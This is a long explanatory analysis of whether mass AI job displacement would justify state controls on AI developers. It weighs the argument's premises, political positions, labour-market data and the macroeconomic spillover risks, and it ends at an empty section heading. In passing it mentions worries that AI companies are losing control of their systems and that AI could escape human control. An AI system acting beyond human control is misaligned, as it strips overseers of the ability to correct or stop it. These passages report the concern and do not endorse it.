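# Should large AI-driven job loss bring national-security-style controls on AI companies?

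## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Some politicians, company executives and researchers argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) put very many people out of work within a few years, governments would be right to control the companies that build it, roughly as they control other strategic or dangerous industries. The idea gained ground quickly in the United States during 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. Within days, President Donald Trump said the government might take shares in them, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Both men talked mostly about sharing the profits. Unemployment was one of several worries, as is usual in this debate, and that makes the argument from job loss hard to test.

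### Terms

A *developer* is a company that builds advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *deployer* is an employer or other organisation that uses a developer's model, such as an insurer that processes claims with one. Deployers mostly decide whether to make the job cuts that developers' models allow, so a rule aimed at one group can miss the other.

*Displacement* means losing a job, or the chance to get one, because AI does the work. For example, Palantir is an American company that sells data and AI software to governments and armed forces. Fore (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*, reported that its chief executive wanted ten times the revenue with 3,600 people, down from 4,100, and planned to rely largely on a hiring freeze. Palantir's annual report for 2025 gave a headcount of 4,429, so the workforce had not yet begun to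 shrink. People who would have been hired there if software had not done the work count as displaced, but layoff figures will not include them.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a shock in one part of the economy spreads until the whole system stops working normally. The term comes from finance. *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) describes this risk in the banking system before 2008, when banks hid their borrowing in separate entities, nobody could see who owed what to whom, and one failure could bring down others unpredictably. In the job-loss version, the shock is millions of households losing their pay instead of a bank failing.

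*National-security-style controls* are state powers over who may build, release, export or own a technology, such as licences, government review before release, export bans and public ownership. The term applies whatever the reason for using these powers. *Soft nationalisation* is the gradual form, in which the state gains control through rules, contracts and shareholdings without a full takeover. Neither is unusual in the United States in 2026. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, including Intel.

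### Five premises

Advocates rarely set the argument out step by step. Written out, it needs these premises:

1. AI will displace very many workers within a few years.
2. Displacement on that scale would harm the economy as a whole, beyond the people who lose their jobs.
3. Developers do not bear that cost, and helping the workers would not be enough.
4. States may restrict private firms that threaten harm on this scale.
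5. The controls would work, at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. The odds also depend on which control is proposed. Premise 5 could easily hold for a duty to report how customers use a model, but it is much harder to establish for public ownership.

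The premises also differ in kind. The first two are economic forecasts. Premise 3 combines a claim about *externalities* (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and aren't reflected in its price) with a claim that income support and retraining would fall short. An economist could expect terrible job losses but reject premise 3 because they believe generous benefits would contain the damage. Premise 4 is about law and political morality, so unemployment figures can't settle it.

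Public confidence in premise 1 sometimes rests on very little evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of mass unemployment among office workers, and Sanders often cites a figure of nearly 100 million American jobs that could be lost over ten years. That figure comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), by Senate HELP Committee minority staff. The staff gave ChatGPT the federal government's catalogue of job descriptions and asked it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. The figure is therefore a chatbot's opinion about what machines might be able to do, and it doesn't show whether employers would cut those jobs. It also covers ten years, which is much longer than the "few" in premise 1.

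### A prediction, a demand and a condition

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, predicted at an investors' summit in March 2026 that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar job and also set out to "screw the military", the government would nationalise the technology. As background, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company was about* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and that the government had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Palantir's own products run partly on Anthropic's models, so Karp had a commercial stake in ending the dispute.

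Karp's claim that job loss plus a fight with the military leads to nationalisation does not imply that job loss alone would. He seems to have paired the two for a reason. He described the threatened office workers as mostly Democratic, and he feared a "horseshoe effect" in which left and right agree on nothing except nationalising the industry. Job loss would anger the left and defiance of the military would anger the right, so without the Pentagon dispute the right would lose its motive for nationalisation.

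By June, the reported version of the argument no longer mentioned the military. Karp told TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI owns, that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". On 10 June he told CNBC that Sanders's demand for half would look timid within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI* (2026).

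This is a political forecast, and it can come true whether or not the five premises are true. Karp urged executives to stop crediting AI for layoffs that had other causes, such as a stronger competitor, because doing so feeds the backlash. If he is right, voters could demand nationalisation over displacement that never happened. It is also possible that all five premises are true and Congress does nothing. Karp was warning his peers about a backlash that would "consume us", rather than recommending nationalisation. He later came closer to recommending it, but for a different reason. *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning* (Stenlund, 2026) reports him saying in September that the government must take on more of the risk because AI companies could otherwise face unlimited claims for damages.

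Sanders called for AI to be slowed down in remarks at Stanford University in February 2026, which Gambino reports in *Slow this thing down*. He makes his fullest case about job loss in a Fox News opinion piece, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*. He argues that AI and robots could cut a firm's labour costs by 80 to 90%, so firms will replace workers wherever they can, and people without wages cannot pay for housing or health care. He adds that if workers and employers stop paying into Social Security and Medicare, the elderly and disabled people who depend on those programmes will also suffer. That last step matters most to the argument because it extends the harm to people who never held the lost jobs.

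Sanders then asks for a halt to new AI data centres until safeguards exist, but job loss is only one of his grounds. The same piece ends by warning of machines beyond human control, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from his Senate office, adds privacy, electricity prices and the environment. In September he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human and able to act beyond human control. His reason, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), was that companies were losing control of their systems, which does not depend on job loss. The journalist Spencer Ackerman also combines job loss with other reasons. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wants the state to seize the companies for the sake of "your life, your job and your freedom", and stresses the companies'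 growing ties to the security services.

Anthropic (2026) takes the conditional position in its *Economic Policy Framework*. It recommends worker support at every level of disruption. If unemployment reached roughly 10% and the economy could no longer adapt, it would also back government rules and incentives for firms to manage the pace of displacement. The rules would have to bind every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the condition was far from being met.

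This position may not count as control of developers at all. The framework refers to "firms", and Anthropic's shorter summary describes encouraging them to manage displacement gradually, which sounds more like a rule for employers. But this is the only one of the three positions that sets a measurable condition and ties the remedy to job loss alone.

### Who disagrees

Many economists reject premise 1 or see no sign of it yet. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market so far. These findings count against the argument, but less decisively than they might seem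 to, because "no net change" could still mean that millions of people lose one job and find another. That becomes a problem if jobs disappear much faster than new ones appear.

Others expect serious displacement but would not restrict AI developers because of it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier coined "j-risk", for job risk, in an essay for the legal site Lawfare. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, argued that lawmakers could in theory have banned the spinning jenny, an eighteenth-century spinning machine, but that in practice productive technologies have outlasted attempts to restrict them. He preferred to collect better data on job loss and give displaced workers emergency payments, perhaps funded by a tax on AI companies. Mendonca and Baily would have regulators designate critical AI providers, much as they designate important banks, to protect the financial system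 from outages and correlated errors. They consider worker displacement the bigger problem, and propose training to address it.

A large group falls somewhere in between. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. The signatories ask for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people, as quoted in Fortune (2026). "Guardrails" could include limits on developers, but the statement does not propose any, so signing it is poor evidence that an economist supports them. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) is more explicit and lists "brakes", measures that buy time, as one of four strategies.

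Others fear state control more than unemployment. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, treats job protection as a standard excuse for political control of new technology. It rejects both outright state ownership and soft nationalisation. It argues that once officials hold a stake, they must decide which firms and uses deserve support, and companies start competing for official favour instead of customers. Its main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. President Jimmy Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn in the late 1970s to deal with the board's problems. Kahn concluded that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. R Street also expects state control to slow American firms in their competition with China and to give politicians influence over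 what AI systems tell the public.

One of R Street's cautionary examples is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A supporter of controls could fairly reply that the plant stayed open. The example shows that a government with a stake in a company may well use it to protect jobs, and that the company then bears the loss.

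R Street objects to premise 5. Its objection is strong against discretionary powers such as shareholdings and case-by-case licences, but weaker against uniform rules, since R Street itself recommends "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations" as the alternative. R Street also doesn't weigh the harm from control against the harm from mass unemployment. Whether stagnation and favouritism are worse than 15% unemployment depends on how long each would last and what else a government could do.

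### Two neighbouring arguments

The best-known case for controlling AI developers is about catastrophic risks, not jobs. Alongside its economic proposals, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents a safety framework that would give governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Its leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems are harms of misuse or malfunction, and testers can look for the dangerous abilities before release. Job loss, by contrast, comes from products that work as intended and that customers buy willingly, often with lower prices for everyone else. Anthropic limits its proposed power to block deployments to catastrophic risks and addresses unemployment separately, in its economic proposals.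 In 2024, Frazier noted that an AI "kill switch" would be little use to a profession losing its livelihood.

The worry about an AI investment bubble is almost the opposite of the worry about mass job loss, which would require AI to succeed. In a January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, senators warned that AI companies might earn too little to service their enormous debts and so set off a financial crisis. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper on over-investment, therefore sets mass job loss aside as a different type of crisis. Both could still happen at once if competition made AI cheap enough for employers to replace staff with it, but left developers unable to repay their lenders. In Senate testimony in June, West (2026) argued that the industry threatens economic and national security "whether or not" the bubble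 bursts, and included job loss among the harms that could follow if the companies' plans succeed.

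## How much work has AI displaced so far, and how fast could that change?

As of December 2026, researchers have not detected any rise in American unemployment caused by AI. AI has probably made it harder for people in their early twenties to get hired in occupations such as programming and customer service, though this is disputed. So the large displacement in premise 1 has not happened yet. The evidence on whether it will happen within a few years is much weaker.

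### The headline figures

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. AI can do more of the work in graduates' jobs than in most others, so a wave of white-collar job loss should have raised the graduate unemployment rate.

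Unemployment fell even though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs than a year earlier, because the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about a million. Someone who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months and that, with net immigration near zero, most estimates imply this is enough to stop unemployment from rising. A modest amount of displacement might therefore not show up in the unemployment rate. But none of this is evidence of displacement by AI in particular, and lower immigration could explain some of the fall in the labour force.

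### Young workers

The best evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

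Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its old level instead of 110%). The shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

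Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much where exposure was highest as where it was lowest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other research suggesting that layoffs rose among exposed graduates in California, but most of the harm seems to fall on people who were never hired.

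One result suggests that AI has reduced employment of young workers. Their employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them, but not in those where people mostly use it for help. High interest rates or the end of remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

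Education is the main reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, their employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may replace graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The data don't show which explanation is right. The exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

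Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. So even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would come to roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample. That loss is terrible for people looking for a first job, but it is far too small to support premise 1.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked at unemployment instead of headcount in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They measured exposure by the tasks people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use as an aid. Using the government's monthly household survey, they found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose jobs had no measured exposure has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

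A null result is evidence only against effects large enough to detect. By the study's estimate, its method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment. It should therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", which would double that group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it could miss a rise of half a point.

They did find that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, though the result is only just statistically significant. The drop fits the payroll evidence, but some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found different work or gone back to school.

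By July, McCrory had newer data and found the same result on unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. There is reason for caution because Anthropic sells the product whose effects McCrory measures. But its chief executive has been warning of mass unemployment, so it isn't obvious which finding would suit the company.

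Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab checked whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast, as they would expect if AI were restructuring the economy. As of October 2025, they had found nothing remarkable, according to Anthropic's summary of their work.

All the comparisons between exposed and unexposed workers can miss job losses that spread from one group to the other. If displaced office workers take jobs in shops and restaurants and push other people out of work, unemployment could rise in both groups while the gap between them stays the same. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also has problems, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Firms that adopt may have been growing or shrinking anyway, and some firms may stop hiring in anticipation of tools they haven't bought yet. An adopter may also take customers from a rival that hasn't adopted AI, and the rival's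 layoffs then look like evidence that not adopting leads to job losses. Economists still disagree about how many American jobs trade with China eliminated, so they are unlikely to settle the question for AI quickly.

### What employers say

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. It has recorded AI as a separate reason since 2023. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total. They blamed it for 142,393 cuts from January to November, up 160% from a year earlier.

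Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in those eleven months, down 41% from 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of the fall came from a sharp drop in government cuts, but the rest of the economy also announced over a fifth fewer. If AI were adding to layoffs, the total might be expected to rise, so either other causes of layoffs shrank quickly or some employers now blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

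The monthly figures also vary widely. AI's share of announced cuts was 7% in January and 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May. It was under 3% in October and 28% in November. Employers' use of AI did not rise and fall like that, so a few big announcements probably explain the swings. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) warns that the count mixes immediate cuts with distant ones, and layoffs with jobs that employers don't refill when someone leaves. The count also misses jobs that firms cut in small batches.

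The count is still a useful record of what employers are planning. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said November's announcements came from "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". If cuts continue across industries, it will be harder to dismiss them as a correction after the technology industry's hiring boom.

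### Call centres

Customer service is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so displacement should appear there early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarterly readings, but in none of the 62 before them, which go back to 2009.

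The timing is consistent with AI as the cause, but a global headcount can't show how much of the decline came from chatbots rather than weak demand or better self-service websites. In the Philippines, where foreign companies send much of this work, the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry also does many other kinds of work, and it may be gaining jobs that richer countries are losing. Still, a decline of 5% in almost three years, in one of the easiest occupations to automate, is slow compared with the forecasts.

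### The forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The one-year mark passed in May 2026, with unemployment at about 4.3%. The five-year mark is May 2030, so the forecast could still come true. Amodei's view has changed since he made it, as Lichtenberg recounts. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people may expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

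In July 2026, economists and technology leaders warned that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" (Bramwell 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). They claimed less than Amodei did, because something can be worth preparing for without being likely. Their warning is consistent with low unemployment today, but it doesn't establish premise 1.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the forecasters into three camps:

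- **The alarmed** expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade.
- **The patient** expect AI to change work gradually, over several decades or longer.
- **The excited** expect AI to create more opportunities for human workers than it eliminates.

The alarmed disagree with the patient about speed and with the excited about what happens to demand. When a service gets cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment grows, and whole new occupations may appear. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But he gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Making checkouts cheaper doesn't make shoppers need more of them, so the shop ends up with three fewer jobs. The alarmed add that if AI keeps improving, it may take the new jobs as well.

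Past forecasts of this sort give little reason for confidence. Anthropic's economists point out that a prominent study once classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet a decade later employment in most of them was still growing healthily. The study had measured which jobs could move abroad. AI exposure scores similarly measure what a machine could do, and they have the same weakness as a guide to what employers will do.

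### Fast capabilities, slower adoption

The evidence on capabilities favours those who are alarmed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year and reach nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

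Some of the patient camp's evidence now looks old. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects that would take a person several days. In March 2026 the best AI system matched human quality on only 4.17% of them. At METR's pace, the time horizon would have more than quadrupled between then and November. Models did much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that take an average of seven hours. On a subset of those tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released that same March, as equal to or better than human work 83% of the time. Models could evidently do many well-defined tasks long before they could deliver a whole project.

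METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked, and a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs, so its result doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. The patient camp's argument about reliability therefore holds up better than its argument about capability. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work, because nobody knows in advance which 1% is wrong.

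Employers are also slow to use what already exists. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude was covering 33% of them. Laws, old software and the need for human sign-off hold adoption back. For example, a model could help authorise repeat prescriptions, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do so. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) finds that firms' adoption has accelerated, though unevenly. Fortune (2026) reports that in Anthropic's scenarios for the economy, published in September 2026, the speed of adoption matters as well as what models can do.

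The biggest unknown in premise 1 is how long this lag will last. It could shrink abruptly, because more reliable models need less checking, and because once one company in an industry has reorganised around AI and cut its prices, its competitors may have to follow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to become reliable, but a company can roll out new software much faster than it can replace a fleet of cars.

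### What 10% unemployment would take

Amodei's lower figure of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed Americans, compared with 6.9 million in November. In a simple model, unemployment could reach that level because workers lose jobs faster or because unemployed people find them more slowly. Let *s* be the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment settles at the rate *u* where as many people lose jobs as find them, so *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which gives *u* = *s*/(*s* + *f*). The rates below are illustrative.

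| Case | *s* | *f* | Unemployment | Average time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1.2% | 26% | 4.4% | 3.8 months |
| Mass layoffs | 2.9% | 26% | 10% | 3.8 months |
| Hiring freeze | 1.2% | 10.8% | 10% | 9.3 months |

A hiring freeze can therefore do as much damage as mass layoffs without any extra dismissals, though more slowly. Starting from 4.4%, unemployment would reach about 9.3% after six months of mass layoffs, but only 7.4% after six months of the freeze. The freeze is worse for each unemployed person, however, who takes more than twice as long to find work.

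The illustrative rates are close to current ones. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 0.96% of workers became unemployed that month and 26.2% of unemployed people found jobs. Those rates give an unemployment rate of 3.5%, below the actual 4.1%, because the formula ignores people who enter or leave the labour force. In October, 1.8 million people entered unemployment from outside the labour force, more than the 1.6 million who came from a job. Including all movements into and out of the labour force raises the result to 4.0%. The table's 1.2% is higher than the measured 0.96%, which roughly makes up for the missing entrants.

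By this measure, job losses from AI are far below the level of mass layoffs. Raising *s* from 1.2% to 2.9% would take about 2.8 million extra job losses every month. In 2026, employers blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month.

A general hiring freeze hasn't begun either. From June to October, the monthly share of unemployed people finding work stayed between about 24% and 26%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But a freeze is the more plausible route to 10% unemployment, because employers have already cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI. To raise unemployment that far, the freeze would have to spread to older workers and most occupations. The unemployment rate could also fail to capture its early stages, which matters for any policy that uses that rate as a trigger. For example, a graduate who can't find a first job, stops looking and returns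 to university isn't counted as unemployed.

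## Could AI job loss destabilise the whole economy?

Very fast displacement could cause a recession. A slump that keeps getting worse on its own is much less likely, because the wages employers save become someone else's income, and governments and central banks can replace much of the spending households cut. It is therefore plausible that Premise 2 would hold for a bad year or two, but the case for lasting collapse is weak.

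### Large harms and systemic harms

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) reports that when Detroit's car industry collapsed in the 2000s, house prices there fell 40% and foreclosures tripled. Detroit's collapse didn't bring down the national economy by itself, because most Americans kept their jobs and most lenders had few of their loans in the city.

A harm becomes systemic when the losses it causes lead to further losses. Suppose every dollar of lost income causes other people to lose *r* dollars in the next round. If *r* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total loss is 1/(1 − *r*) times the initial loss, which is double at *r* = 0.5 and ten times at *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. Mass job loss could raise *r* through its effects on spending, loans, taxes and politics.

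### Spending

The best-known account of such a spiral is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 by Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors. In it, share prices have fallen 38% and unemployment is 10.2%. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have cut their spending, and other companies have responded to weaker sales by replacing more workers, in a loop with "no natural brake". Citrini calls this a scenario, not a prediction. Unemployment would have to rise by about six percentage points in the next year and a half to match it.

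Citrini expects AI job losses to have a large effect on spending because AI threatens well-paid jobs. According to Chen, the best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47% to 65% of consumer spending, depending on the survey.

As an illustration, suppose 8 million workers who earn $90,000 each lose their jobs and find no new ones, which would raise unemployment from 4.0% to about 8.6%. Suppose also that benefits replace 40% of their pay, and that they cut their spending by 70 cents for each dollar of income they lose. Citadel Securities (2026) estimates that $650 billion of AI investment equals 2% of American output, which implies that output is about $32 trillion a year.

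| Step | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Lost wages | 720 |
| Benefits | 288 |
| Lost income after benefits | 432 |
| Lost spending, first round | 302 |
| New spending if those who gain the $720 billion spend 35% of it | 252 |
| Net loss of spending | 50 |

The first-round loss is nearly 1% of output. If later rounds doubled it (*r* = 0.5), the total loss would reach 1.9% of output, a little under half the fall during the 2007–09 recession. The benefit figure is generous, since American states cap weekly payments and most stop them after 26 weeks. Without any benefits, the first-round loss would be $504 billion, or 1.6% of output.

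The last two rows of the table matter most. If AI does the same work, the economy still produces as much as before, and the $720 billion goes to shareholders, AI suppliers or customers who pay lower prices. Studies Chen cites suggest that owners of capital spend 30 to 40 cents of each extra dollar. At 35 cents, their spending would replace most of what the displaced workers cut.

Economists mainly attacked the Citrini scenario's idea of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that all output is income for someone, and that the scenario leaves out falling prices, which would slow the downturn. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, gives the example of two married nurses who keep their jobs and pay less for services that AI has made cheaper, which leaves them money to spend on something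 else. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), argues that the owners of AI can't earn billions unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot.

The accounting is right, but it doesn't rule out a recession. If the owners save their gains and nobody invests the savings, output falls until income and spending match again, and the accounts still balance. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the economist Alex Imas, works through an extreme case in which workers' share of national income drops from 60% to 5%, prices fall by 30%, and people soon have all the goods they want. With no investment, output falls by 48%. If firms can invest, they must invest more than half of output, up from 15%, to keep the economy at its old size. Imas thinks these conditions are too extreme to expect. The 8 million lost jobs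 in the calculation would shift only about 2% of national income away from workers.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that a sustained slump would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from government, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. If companies tried to automate everything at once, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Those conditions are reasonable for a slump lasting many years, but a recession would require much less. Displaced workers with little saved cut their spending within weeks, while shareholders may take years to spend or invest their gains. Some of the money would also leave the country to pay for imported chips.

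The sum also leaves out the effect of fear on spending. Workers who still have jobs may save more in case they lose them. If labour income is about 56% of output, or $18 trillion, saving one extra cent of every dollar would remove another $180 billion of spending. This could happen before many people had lost their jobs, and even if the predictions that frightened workers were wrong.

Central banks normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. In February 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook warned that the Fed might be unable to counter unemployment caused by AI (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). In a productivity boom, unemployment can rise even when the economy has no spare capacity. Cutting rates could then raise inflation rather than employment, according to Longport's *Federal Reserve Governor warns*. The same article reports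 that another governor, Christopher Waller, thought Citrini had exaggerated AI's effect on jobs.

Cook's worry is almost the reverse of Citrini's, because if spending is strong enough to cause inflation, demand hasn't collapsed. If demand does collapse, inflation should fall and the Fed can cut rates, unless they are already close to zero. So the unemployment the Fed is least able to cure is also the kind least likely to set off a spiral, though it could still be terrible for the people affected. In *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, another governor, Barr (2026), described a rapid-adoption scenario in which much of the population becomes "essentially unemployable" (quoted in Yardeni Research, 2026).

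Governments could also support demand by spending far more than the benefits already included in the sum. Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"* accepts that demand could fall if companies hoarded their profits, but argues that governments could tax those profits and spend the money. The pandemic showed that governments can act on a huge scale. Lost spending would keep causing further losses only if companies kept replacing workers as sales fell, owners hoarded their gains, and governments did too little or acted too late.

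### Loans

Missed loan payments could turn a loss of income into a financial crisis. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages. Before 2008, many lenders made loans that borrowers could never have afforded. In the Citrini scenario, banks make sound loans, but the borrowers later lose their careers to AI.

Chen estimates the risk of default using a formula that compares a borrower's income with their debt payments and allows for income that varies from year to year. For what Chen calls a representative prime borrower, the yearly chance of default rises from 2.1% to 18.1% after a 20% pay cut, and to 40.3% after a 30% cut.

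But this borrower spends two-thirds of their income on debt payments, which few lenders would consider safe. If payments took 40% of income, the chance of default after a 30% pay cut would be about 0.3% under the same formula. If that borrower lost their job and received 40% of their former pay in benefits, the chance would be 50%. Widespread pay cuts therefore threaten mortgage lenders much less than Chen's example suggests, but long spells of unemployment remain dangerous. Savings, a partner's wages or the sale of the house would reduce the risk in both cases.

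If half of the 8 million displaced workers had mortgages averaging $300,000, and half of those borrowers defaulted, about $600 billion of loans would go bad. That is less than 5% of the mortgage market, and lenders would recover much of it by selling the homes, though this would be harder if thousands of homes in San Francisco or Seattle went on sale at once. Chen lists three conditions for a systemic mortgage crisis: the income losses must last, they must hit many similar borrowers together, and lenders must be unable or unwilling to renegotiate. AI could cause the first two. The third depends on interest rates, house prices and what regulators allow. The shock would reinforce itself if falling house prices made banks lend less and the lack of credit led to more job losses.

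The scenario's other financial weak point is private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds manage about $2.5 trillion worldwide and have lent heavily to software companies. Many of those companies charge for each employee who uses their product, so when a customer cuts 15% of its staff, it also cancels 15% of its licences. Investors in the funds can't withdraw their money quickly, which should prevent anything like a bank run. But some of the money belongs to life insurers, and Citrini imagines regulators ordering them to hold more capital against these loans. The insurers would then have to raise money or sell assets in a market that is already falling.

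In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith (2026) considers a crisis caused by failing business models vaguely plausible but unlikely. Such a crisis wouldn't require mass unemployment. A software company could default because its customers had used AI to write their own programs, even if those customers laid nobody off. Chen adds that high debts and hard-to-value loans made private credit fragile before AI.

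### Taxes

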